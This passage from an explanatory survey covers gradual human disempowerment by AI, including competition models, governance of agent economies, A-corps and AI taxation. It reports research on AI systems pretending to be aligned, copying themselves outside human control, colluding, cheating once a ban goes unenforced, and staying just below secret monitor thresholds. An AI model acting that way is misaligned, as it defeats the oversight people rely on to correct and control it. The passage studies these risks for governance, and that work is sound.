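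This process might start while people are still involved in all the important work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI agents working alone. These teams could displace people who work without AI if they are cheaper or more capable, even if their work reflects human values less well. Counting how many decisions involve a human would not reveal this change.

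### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about how competition could lead to extinction. Several software companies sell AI tools that recommend business decisions, and managers discover that the tools can do almost their entire job. Companies that do not use them fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with each other, until they form a self-sufficient "production web". Within a few years these companies replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

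At first people benefit from cheap and plentiful goods, which also makes it hard to prove in court that the companies are doing harm. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need for an audit. Even the companies' own boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

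Critch then tells two more versions of the story, and both end the same way as the first. In the second, AI replaces engineers before managers. In the third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow quickly, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls a pattern like this a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it tends to resume after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and someone who wanders off soon catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one person from going along. Similarly, if a government shut down one company in the production web, a competitor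 could take over its customers. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as building AI systems that strongly prefer not to push humans aside.

The stories show how such a process could unfold, but not that it is likely. The least convincing step is that companies stop benefiting their owners. A company could automate everything, produce as efficiently as its rivals and still pay its profits to shareholders, who would spend some of the money on food and clean water. It would grow more slowly than a company that reinvested everything, but it need not go bankrupt. The stories therefore require owners to gradually give up control of their companies, and owners would need a reason to do so.

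### A race that both firms would rather avoid

An invented example shows how competition could give them that reason. Two firms each choose between having people review their AI systems' decisions and automating fully. The table gives their yearly profits in millions.

| | Firm B keeps human review | Firm B automates fully |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps human review | 10 each | A 3, B 13 |
| Firm A automates fully | A 13, B 3 | 8 each |

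A firm that automates alone answers customers faster and takes many from its rival. If both automate, neither gains customers, price cuts use up the savings, and both pay for mistakes that a reviewer would have caught. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so both firms automate and earn 8, though both would earn 10 if neither automated.

Suppose a government penalises full automation through fines, liability or a tax. While both firms use human review, either would gain 3 by automating alone, so a penalty above 3 is enough to deter it. Once both have automated, either would lose 5 by bringing back human review alone, so only a penalty above 5 would make it switch back. A penalty of 4 would therefore preserve human review but not restore it. If inspectors caught only one violation in four, the fine would have to exceed 12 to preserve human review and 20 to restore it.

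The penalty also has to apply to both firms. If firm B is abroad and automates without penalty, a penalty of 6 makes firm A keep its reviewers, but firm A then earns only 3. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least power.

The example is too hopeful in one respect, because both firms lose from the race and would therefore welcome a law that bound them equally. If each earned 11 when both automated, they would lobby against the law, even if the public lost more than the firms gained. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth for this kind of lobbying.

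Aligning each firm's AI with its owner would not end the race. A perfectly aligned adviser would recommend automation, because the owner earns more that way whatever the rival does. If both owners followed such advice, each would therefore end up with 8. To keep up, an owner might also tell an AI manager to consult people less often. The manager would obey and then have to guess more often what the owner wanted. Even if it guessed right 99.99% of the time, it would make about 100 wrong decisions in every million.

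The two advisers might instead negotiate a binding agreement to keep human review. But competition law might forbid it, and advisers that could make and enforce such an agreement could also fix prices, as Anthropic's agents did. So people would need AI systems to cooperate on some matters and compete on others.

### Is human review already disappearing?

Human review can lapse without anyone abolishing it. Chin and colleagues argue that control requires enough capacity to deal with obstacles, including the ability to intervene often enough. A reviewer who has the authority to stop any transaction but has time to read only one in a thousand lacks that capacity.

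*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes several dangers of using many agents. Agents can overload human oversight faster than people can intervene, and their messages to each other may become hard for people to follow. When agents from different companies interact, failures may arise that no single company's controls can reach. The report sets out a framework for thinking about these risks. It does not survey companies, so it does not show how many have cut back human review.

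It also reports that AI agents still invent answers, lose track of long tasks and misjudge how certain they are. These failures slow the process because they give companies a commercial reason to keep people checking the agents' work. Agents have improved fastest in programming, where software can test the result. They struggle most in long-term planning and in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can check the work. If the third premise of *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, human review should disappear first where mistakes do little harm and are easy to find, and only later in courts and ministries.

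### When selection favours AI that helps people

Competition also affects which AI systems people and companies copy and run most widely. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a model from evolutionary biology to study when this process favours systems that help humans. In the model, each system belongs to a family with a shared design. It either spends part of its resources on a service to humans ("aligned" behaviour) or spends all of them on copying itself ("self-directed" behaviour).

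Helping humanity in general gives a family of AI systems no advantage over its rivals, because they benefit just as much from a larger and richer human population. Aligned behaviour spreads only if humans favour the systems that helped them. In the model, this favouritism matters most after a failure that hits the whole family, such as a fault in the weights its systems share. If humans repair the helpful systems first, helping humans works as insurance against such failures.

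Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in each generation of AI systems, *c* the share of resources that helping costs, and *R* the AI's ability to repair itself as a fraction of humans' ability to repair it. If humans always recognise which systems helped them and offer no other reward, selection favours an aligned share of

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)*R*,

or zero if this is negative and one if it is above one. With a 2% chance of failure and a cost of 10%, the aligned share is 20% for an AI that cannot repair itself. It falls to about 10% if *R* is 0.1 and to zero once *R* exceeds about 0.2.

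Humans may die out even if a share of AI behaviour stays aligned. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned behaviour makes the human population grow, that self-directed behaviour makes it shrink, and that both effects become stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to humans. If the two kinds of behaviour are equally powerful and humans' own growth is small by comparison, close to half of all AI behaviour must be aligned, so 10% falls far short. With a share that low, the human population eventually falls to zero if AI can multiply fast enough without human help. In this model, an AI that cannot recover from failures without humans cannot wipe them out, because it declines as they do.

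The outcome can also depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that began in the same state and differed only in when failures occurred. Humans reached lasting growth within ten generations in 52% of them. In one run that ended badly for humans, the AI population had only one failure in the first human generation, compared with five in a run that ended well. With fewer failures, AI grew too fast for humans to catch up.

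Humans can also control AI directly, by refusing to deploy or fund systems they judge to be self-directed. But a system can avoid punishment by pretending to be aligned, or by copying itself outside human control. In Lo and Zhao's example, helping humans reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending reduces it by 15% and escaping reduces it by 20%. Humans misjudge one in ten of the systems that neither pretend nor escape. The table shows how fast each type grows, where 1 is the growth of a self-directed system that nobody penalises.

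| Growth lost by a system judged self-directed | Self-directed | Aligned | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Aligned systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A milder penalty does not make up for what they lose by helping. A harsher one hurts the aligned systems that humans misjudge, while systems that only pretend to be aligned avoid it altogether. Harsh penalties would not cause this harm if humans never misjudged an aligned system, so better evaluation can help aligned systems even where a harsher penalty would hurt them.

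The effects of control also fade once it ends. Suppose that people then stop favouring systems that help them, that helping reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per generation, and that 50 generations of AI pass in one human generation. The ratio of systems that always help to self-directed ones would fall about thirteenfold in that time. People may well stop favouring helpful systems, because finding out which ones were helpful takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit.

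Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the quantities. They also assume that self-directed AI reduces the human population, which largely determines how bad the model's outcomes can be. The model tracks population size rather than human influence.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

For most of this process, humans would still own the companies and elect the governments. Shareholders could dismiss an AI manager, and a large majority of voters could demand a law requiring human review. As long as AI systems cannot own anything, all profits belong to some human or human institution. The danger would then be rule by a few people rather than the disempowerment of humanity.

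Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians may come to rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is, which would leave them and their voters with only nominal control. They also argue that owning property does not guarantee lasting power. English landowners kept their estates during the industrial revolution but lost much of their influence to entrepreneurs. That example is only partly relevant, because the entrepreneurs were human and the landowners did not starve.

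In an online discussion, one of Kulveit's co-authors argued that serious disempowerment could happen even if safeguards such as limits on AI rights did not fail completely, and expected those limits to fail first. If so, the property rights that Assadi, Salib and Goldstein propose to protect against violent conflict could speed up gradual disempowerment.

### Could AI advisers warn people in time?

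Aligned AI systems might notice the danger before people do and explain it to them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online critique, argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and better decisions could give them more effective control over their situation. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats all delegation as a loss, even delegation that people could reverse.

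A warning would not stop the race between the two firms, since both already know they would be better off if neither automated. Advisers would help more by finding an agreement that all sides could accept and checking that everyone kept to it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep pace with automated competitors. But most people would get their advisers from large companies, under rules set by governments. An adviser loyal to its developer, or one that avoids anything its government might consider subversive, may describe the problem accurately and still refuse to help people organise against it.

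The same critique argues that people could deal with gradual disempowerment as problems appeared, whereas the signs of an AI takeover or a coup might come too late. Its author considers gradual disempowerment about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. Both figures are personal judgments, and the gap between them shows how little evidence constrains such estimates.

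People may get more or less warning depending on how companies organise their work. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that employ both people and AI systems can replace their workers gradually as AI improves. But if some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can put all the human-only firms out of business at once. Employment figures might look healthy until shortly before that happened. Reversing the change may also be difficult, since in the two-firm example, bringing back human review takes a larger penalty than keeping it.

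*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. It criticises Kulveit and colleagues, as well as the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI to accumulate. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed people, people would keep much of their influence. A later pause would help less, because competition would continue to spread the AI systems that already existed.

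People would also have to notice the change before they could reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They also want governments to require human oversight of critical decisions and to limit what AI systems can own. But they expect such rules to work mainly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them.

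## Rules for populations of AI agents and who enforces them

Any limit on what AI systems may own or decide would have to apply to very large numbers of agents with many different owners. Today's safeguards mostly deal with one model at a time. A developer tests its model, trains it to refuse harmful requests and monitors how people use it. But agents that each passed their tests may still cause harm once they trade and share work. Some researchers therefore want to govern agents partly as people govern each other, through institutions such as markets, registries and courts.

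### General intelligence from a network of lesser agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could emerge from a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. They call such a network a *patchwork AGI*. Plans for controlling AGI usually assume instead that one developer will build it as a single system and can test it before release.

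Four AI agents could work together on a financial report. One takes the job and divides it up, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. A network with enough different skills, and a good way of finding the right agent for each job, might be able to do nearly everything people do.

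This argument relies partly on the uneven skills of 2025 models, which could answer expert questions but still make elementary mistakes. Stronger single models weaken that part. The economic part is more durable because most tasks do not need the best and most expensive model. Companies will therefore often prefer several cheaper, specialised agents, which common communication standards make easier to combine.

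A patchwork AGI might go unnoticed, because no developer would have meant to build it and each owner would see only what its own agents did. It could also appear suddenly if someone introduced a better program for assigning tasks to existing agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members could, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. People might also work inside such a network, but if the agents chose the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs, humans would take part in much of the work without directing it.

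### Markets, records, reputations and inspectors

DeepMind's researchers start with the design of the market in which agents trade. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careless agents could undercut careful ones. The market would have to reward safe conduct as well as finished work, for example by certifying safe agents so that their owners can charge more. It would also need circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when transactions surge or one group rapidly accumulates computing power. The mildest response would raise fees for a few agents, and the most severe would halt all non-essential activity.

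To make agents' actions auditable, the market would keep a tamper-proof log of transactions and decisions, so investigators could trace a harmful outcome back through a long chain of agents. An agent's reputation would then determine which jobs it could get. Before high-stakes work, it would also have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

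Such deposits might have to be large. If the overseer catches one cheat in five, and an agent could gain $1 million by cheating and keep it even if caught, the deposit would have to exceed $5 million. That would also exclude most honest agents.

Finally, human inspectors would have the authority to investigate and intervene, with automated monitors to help them keep up. Some alarm thresholds would be secret, because agents that knew 1,000 transactions a minute set off an alarm could stop at 999. Inspectors would also need to know which tasks an agent had passed on to others, because those tasks might continue after inspectors shut the agent down.

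Tomašev and colleagues think that a network like this could be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internals. This is one of the better arguments for having many AI systems, but it assumes that agents transact where regulators can see them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face built their own message board in an environment meant to keep them apart.

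### What it costs to seal off an agent economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, considers how far to separate an agent economy from the human one. It calls an economy *permeable* if events inside it can affect the world outside and vice versa. The researchers worry about crashes like the one in May 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. In a permeable agent economy, a similar crash could spread to ordinary businesses and savers before anyone understood what was happening.

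A complete seal would prevent this, but it would also make the agent economy useless, because an agent could not, for example, pay a hotel to book a holiday. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider partial barriers, such as a separate currency that agents use among themselves and exchange for ordinary money only at supervised points. If prices in the agent market collapsed, the supervisors could suspend the exchange while they investigated.

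Human supervision takes more work as trade grows. Suppose agents make a million transactions a day, one in a thousand needs human approval, and each approval takes five minutes. Approvals would then take about 83 hours of work a day, which requires about ten reviewers. If trade grows a hundredfold, the market would need about 1,000 reviewers, or more transactions would have to go through unchecked. A separate currency would also protect people less as the agent economy grew. If most companies earned their income in the agent economy, a crash there would also crash the human economy.

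No single company or government can decide how permeable the agent economy will be. Each company gains by connecting its agents directly to customers and suppliers, even if everyone would be safer with more barriers. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate coordination, a vast and permeable agent economy will emerge.

A separate currency could also give people some purchasing power even if nobody needed their labour. The researchers borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. Each person's AI assistant could receive an equal budget to bid for shared resources such as computing time. However, better assistants would probably bid more skilfully, and people would depend on the currency's issuer to keep issuing it.

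### Which AI did it?

Penalties and reputations work only if someone can tell which agent did what. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how difficult this could be with a story set in 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out cheap agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

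Arbel and colleagues think the law needs two kinds of identification for AI agents. *Thin identity* connects each action to a responsible human. DeepMind's researchers would likewise give every agent, including agents created by other agents, a digital identity tied to its legal owner. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes tying agents to legal entities backed by humans. *Thick identity* picks out an AI agent, or a group of them, that has stable goals and that a court can reward or punish. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is not enough by itself because fining an owner who could not have prevented one harm will not enable him to prevent the next.

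They propose the *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. A person registers the company and discloses who owns it.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. The law treats an action as the company's only if someone signs it with this key or with a permission derived from it.
3. The manager gives other agents limited permissions. One might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
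4. Anyone who deals with one of these agents checks its permission against a public registry.

In the internet story, investigators could find out which permission the agent had used and trace it to the company and its owner, even if the agent had since disappeared.

Thick identity is supposed to follow from the manager's interests. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, and in this scheme they would hold them through A-corps. A manager that gave broad permissions to agents with different goals could lose everything to them, so it would choose its subordinates carefully. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Those that survived would behave roughly like single agents that wanted to protect their assets, so a court could influence them through fines.

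An A-corp can pay fines only up to what it owns, so one with $10,000 would lose no more by causing $10 million of damage than by causing $10,000. Arbel and colleagues would give the human owners limited liability, as ordinary shareholders have, though courts could hold owners personally liable if those owners had deliberately left the company without enough money. DeepMind's researchers suggest compulsory insurance, whose price would rise with the risk. Insurers would struggle to set that price for rare disasters that have never happened.

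Human ownership can also weaken incentives for the AI. A fine deters an AI manager only if it expects to use the company's money for something it wants, but the owner could withdraw all the profits. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners might let successful managers spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. Giving managers more of this money would make fines a better deterrent, but it would also let them do more without their owners' approval.

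Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and some buyers would prefer not to know whom they were dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that take significant actions in public to register, and businesses to check them, much as banks have to check their customers. An unregistered copy that had escaped its developer would then have trouble buying computing power, though it might still steal some.

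### Wealth that AI systems control

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that if A-corps succeed, they will accumulate resources, and AI systems may end up controlling a large part of the economy. But they argue that without A-corps, the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban them from critical sectors, allow only those with a good record to grow large, or require developers to vary their training methods so that A-corps do not all have the same goals.

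This reply assumes that voters will still be able to make and enforce such laws, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. The registry could help somewhat if it were combined with financial reports to show how much wealth AI-run companies manage. Governments would find it hard to limit that wealth without knowing its size.

The process that is supposed to create thick identity is more worrying because it favours groups of AI systems that share a goal, guard their resources and exclude agents they do not trust. Such groups would be easier for courts to identify and fine, but also better at pursuing goals that conflict with human interests. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that profit from trade to defend the legal order from any that turn against it. Whether they would also defend humans depends on the same doubtful premises as Assadi's argument for property rights.

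### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, looks beyond markets. He takes ideas from research on how communities share resources, how groups arrive at reliable knowledge and how organisations work, and applies them to AI agents that do science. His seven principles are roughly these:

1. Agents that benefit from a shared resource have to contribute to it. For example, an operator whose agents submit papers also has to provide reviews.
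2. Those who hold authority, such as editors, record their reasons, and others can appeal to someone independent.
3. Institutions separate tasks that might distort each other, such as judging whether a result is sound and deciding how much attention it deserves.
4. Reviewers have different operators and, where possible, run on different models, and they give their verdicts before they see anyone else's.
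5. Published results remain open to challenge, and agents earn credit for finding errors.
6. Humans decide on goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue the goals.
7. Institutions monitor how agents respond to the rules, and humans oversee changes to them.

The sixth principle matters most for disempowerment, because a group of agents could follow the other six and still pursue goals that no human chose. Törnberg adds that the humans in charge should answer to the people their decisions affect. He notes that experiments can show whether agents keep to a goal, but not whether the goal is legitimate.

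Because agents can be copied or replaced, Törnberg wants to hold the people or organisations that operate them responsible. He also warns that his rules could backfire. If agents have to review papers to publish their own, they might write superficial reviews or agree to approve each other's work. This concern seems realistic because some pairs of agents accepted each other's work without evidence.

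The principles remain largely untested as rules for AI agents. Törnberg proposes giving groups of agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules, and comparing what they achieve and whether they stay within limits set by humans. He also describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers that puts several of his principles into practice. He discloses that he designed and runs it, and he reports no results from it.

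### The same agents under different rules

Small versions of the experiment Törnberg wants already exist for markets. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under five sets of rules. The buyers valued the product at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each agent could trade once per period. The largest possible total gain was 120, achieved if the three buyers who valued the product most traded with the three sellers with the lowest costs. The table shows how much of this gain the agents achieved.

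| Trading rule | Average of four models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches them | 88.6% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
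| Random pairs bargain | 56.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The average also includes GPT-5 mini. The rules also affected who benefited. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices, but 14.3% when buyers posted them, because whichever side set the prices tended to make generous offers.

Regulators may therefore be able to change what a group of agents does without changing the agents. But no rule was best for every model. Gemini traded perfectly when a program matched the offers and did worst when agents arrived in turn, which was the market where Claude Sonnet did best. Regulators might have to retest their rules whenever developers release a new model. Chupilkin used only one set of values and costs and very short markets, so the exact percentages mean little outside the experiment.

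Those traders also had no particular reason to break the rules. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could gain by colluding. Two AI-run firms repeatedly decided how much of several products to make, and larger quantities meant lower prices. In earlier research, agents in this position had learned to divide the market without being told to. Each firm specialised in different products so that they competed less.

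The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the firms faced no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a public document listed the violations, the penalties and the ways to regain good standing. A separate program looked for signs of collusion in the market's results, imposed the listed penalties and kept a permanent record. It did not alter the firms' decisions directly.

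Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs without rules (50%) and 5 runs with enforcement (5.6%). The average score on the researchers' collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban alone made no reliable difference. This fits DeepMind's mathematics experiment, where agents cheated despite a ban once they saw that nobody enforced it.

This is encouraging evidence for institutions, but enforcement was easy because the firms could not hide their output from the enforcer, bribe it or move to a market without it. The researchers also measured collusion through the structure of the market, which the enforcer monitored too, so both might have missed less visible collusion. *Institutional AI* made its rules public, whereas DeepMind's researchers want to hide some of theirs. A regulator could perhaps do both, just as tax authorities publish the penalties but not how they choose whom to audit.

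*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that such experiments often involve only two agents and a fixed way of interacting. These experiments don't show whether the same penalties would work on thousands of agents that can choose their partners, create new agents or leave.

### Who could enforce such rules today

Who can enforce a rule depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer uses several agents to process its claims. In the second, several organisations use a shared platform and accept its rules, so the platform can exclude an agent that misbehaves. The third is the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. From the first setting to the third, an organisation has less control over what happens to its own agents and depends more on shared rules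 and public infrastructure.

Most new AI law deals with developers:

- In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers. Developers of the most capable models also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents.
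- Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028.
- Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

These four measures could make individual models safer, and an audit might reveal that a company's agents tend to collude. But none of the measures sets general rules for how agents with different owners may deal with each other. If agents from two developers jointly cause harm, each developer may have done everything the law requires.

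Older laws fill part of this gap, because companies can be liable when their agents commit fraud, break into computers or breach a contract. These laws work less well when the harm comes from a pattern of behavior that nobody agreed on. Competition law, for example, distinguishes rivals that agree to fix prices from rivals that merely react to each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that algorithms blur this distinction. If agents learn to keep prices high by watching each other, a court may find no agreement.

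A public registry and a supervised market would give governments more control, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture this central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. An official who controlled the registry could suspend every agent except those of his allies, and so gain much of the power that a balance between AI systems was meant to prevent. Dividing control between several bodies would reduce this danger but slow their response when agents had to be stopped quickly.

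### When a state or company opts out

A rule that raises costs gives people a reason to operate where it does not apply. A company can start a copy of its agent in a foreign data centre within minutes, whereas moving a factory takes years. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for international agreements that leave no safe havens for misaligned agents.

A jurisdiction with a large market can enforce some rules without such an agreement. If European companies had to refuse unregistered agents, a foreign owner who wanted European customers would have to register theirs. Arbel and colleagues expect major jurisdictions to create pressure for common standards in this way, and think that countries could recognise each other's registered A-corps as they already recognise ordinary companies. Market pressure should work fairly well against fraud and faulty services, because the agent needs a customer,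 who can turn it away.

Restricting market access works badly against harms that a state can cause without foreign trade, such as letting its agents hack foreign power grids or automating its army. A country that keeps humans in charge of such decisions might fall behind one that does not, and no higher authority could make the second country adopt the same limits. Even a government that preferred common limits might then abandon its own.

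Companies face the same problem when they consider slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

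Suppose one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If it alone slows to half speed, the rival catches up in eight months. If they coordinate and both slow to half speed, the leader keeps its advantage, and regulators have twice as long to prepare for each advance. The evaluators would help by reducing each company's fear that the other was secretly continuing at full speed.

A company that stayed out could still limit how long the agreement lasted. If it started six months behind the leader and continued at full speed, it would catch up within a year. After that, the others would have to bring it into the agreement, accept falling behind or speed up again. An agreement therefore needs to include every company close to the frontier, or governments that can restrain those that refuse. Governments might also have to authorise the agreement, since a pact between rivals to slow down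 could be illegal under competition law.

Slowing the development of new models would not by itself create rules for agents that people already use, and the number of those agents could keep growing. But it would give governments more time to build registries and to test rules for agents with different owners. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if agents become very easy to connect, the agent economy could grow faster than anyone can build the infrastructure to make it safe.

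## Taxes and public ownership of AI income

Governments would have to build registries and supervised markets to restrain AI companies, but they already have tax offices. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that companies know how to file and pay taxes, and governments know how to audit them. The US Congress can also pass tax bills by a simple majority, while many other bills need a larger one.

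A tax on AI could have three aims. It could correct a harm by making whoever causes it pay, raise money for people who no longer earn wages, or slow the transfer of control from people to AI systems by making that transfer more expensive. These aims can conflict, because a tax that stopped companies from automating would raise no money.

| Instrument | What it does best | Effect on the transfer of control |
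|---|---|---|
| Tax on each task a company automates | Corrects harm that layoffs do to other firms | Slows it where people still do the work |
| Tax on AI services that consumers buy | Raises revenue while people do most of the spending | Little |
| Tax on computing power, robots or other AI capital | Raises revenue once AI systems keep most of what they earn | Slows the growth of what AI systems own |
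| Higher tax rate on very large profits | Raises revenue from dominant companies | Little |
| Public shares in AI companies | Give people income that grows with AI | Some, if the shares carry votes |

Faivre and Cen also want to use the revenue to pay for oversight of AI. That spending might do more for human control than the tax itself, because governments struggle to compete with companies for technical experts.

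### Why tax revenue can lag behind a growing economy

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) divides the effects of AI on taxation into two stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the work, but people still own the companies and spend the income. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes that do not benefit people, such as building ever more data centres.

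The first stage is already a problem for governments that rely on taxing work. Labour provides about three quarters of US federal tax revenue, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, a shorter article on the same research. Raising the tax rate on wages can't fully make up for a shrinking wage bill. If *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay, the most a labour tax can raise as a share of output is

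(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

If *ε* is 0.5, for example, the maximum is 46% of output when workers earn 60% of all income. It falls to 18% when they earn 20%, and to about 5% when they earn 5%.

In a hypothetical example, the government taxes labour income at 30% and capital income at 15%. AI then doubles output, while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, if half of capital income escapes tax |
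|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Labour income | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Capital income | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Tax revenue | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 18% | 12% |

After tax, workers take home 28 instead of 42. In the middle case, if the government gave them all the extra revenue, they would recover 12 of the 14 they lost. In the last case, the government would have no extra revenue to give them, although the economy is twice as large. To collect 24% of output again, the government would have to tax capital income at 22.5%, or at 45% if half of it still escaped.

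Some capital income goes untaxed because companies book their profits in countries with low taxes. But an AI company could also owe very little by reinvesting most of its surplus. Corporate taxes generally apply to profits after deducting costs such as interest and the declining value of equipment. Suppose an AI-run company has a surplus of 100, spends 95 of it on new data centres and can deduct that spending at once. It reports a profit of 5, so a 20% tax brings in 1. The next year it is larger and can do the same again. If it also pays few wages and no dividends, taxes on wages and consumer spending will collect little of the surplus either.

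For the first stage, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption. Such a tax reaches people who live on wealth as well as those who live on wages, and it does not penalise investment. They estimate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all its current tax revenue.

For the second stage, they recommend taxing AI capital itself. In their model, one AI entity owns all the capital, and each year the government takes a fraction of it for people to consume. Taking more now leaves less to grow, as with cutting timber from a growing forest. In the simplest version of the model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year.

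That rate gives people the best stream of consumption over time, but it may do little to preserve their influence. Suppose AI systems own 10% of all wealth and their holdings would grow by 20% a year without a tax, while human wealth grows by 5%. The AI systems would own as much as humans after about 16 years. A 4% annual tax on their capital would delay this to about 24 years, if people spent the revenue instead of saving it. A 12.5% tax would prevent it, because both kinds of wealth would then grow equally fast.

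The gap between the two aims depends on what the model assumes about people's preferences. If people are less willing to postpone consumption for faster growth, Korinek and Lockwood's formula gives a rate of about 11% when AI capital grows this fast. That would delay the crossover by a century or more.

### A tax on tokens

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens at the point of sale. If a user's tokens cost $1 and the tax is 10%, the AI company pays 10 cents to the government of the country where the user is. Countries without their own AI companies would therefore also receive tax revenue. Only companies with revenue above a threshold would pay. The rate would vary by model, and also by language because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than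 in another.

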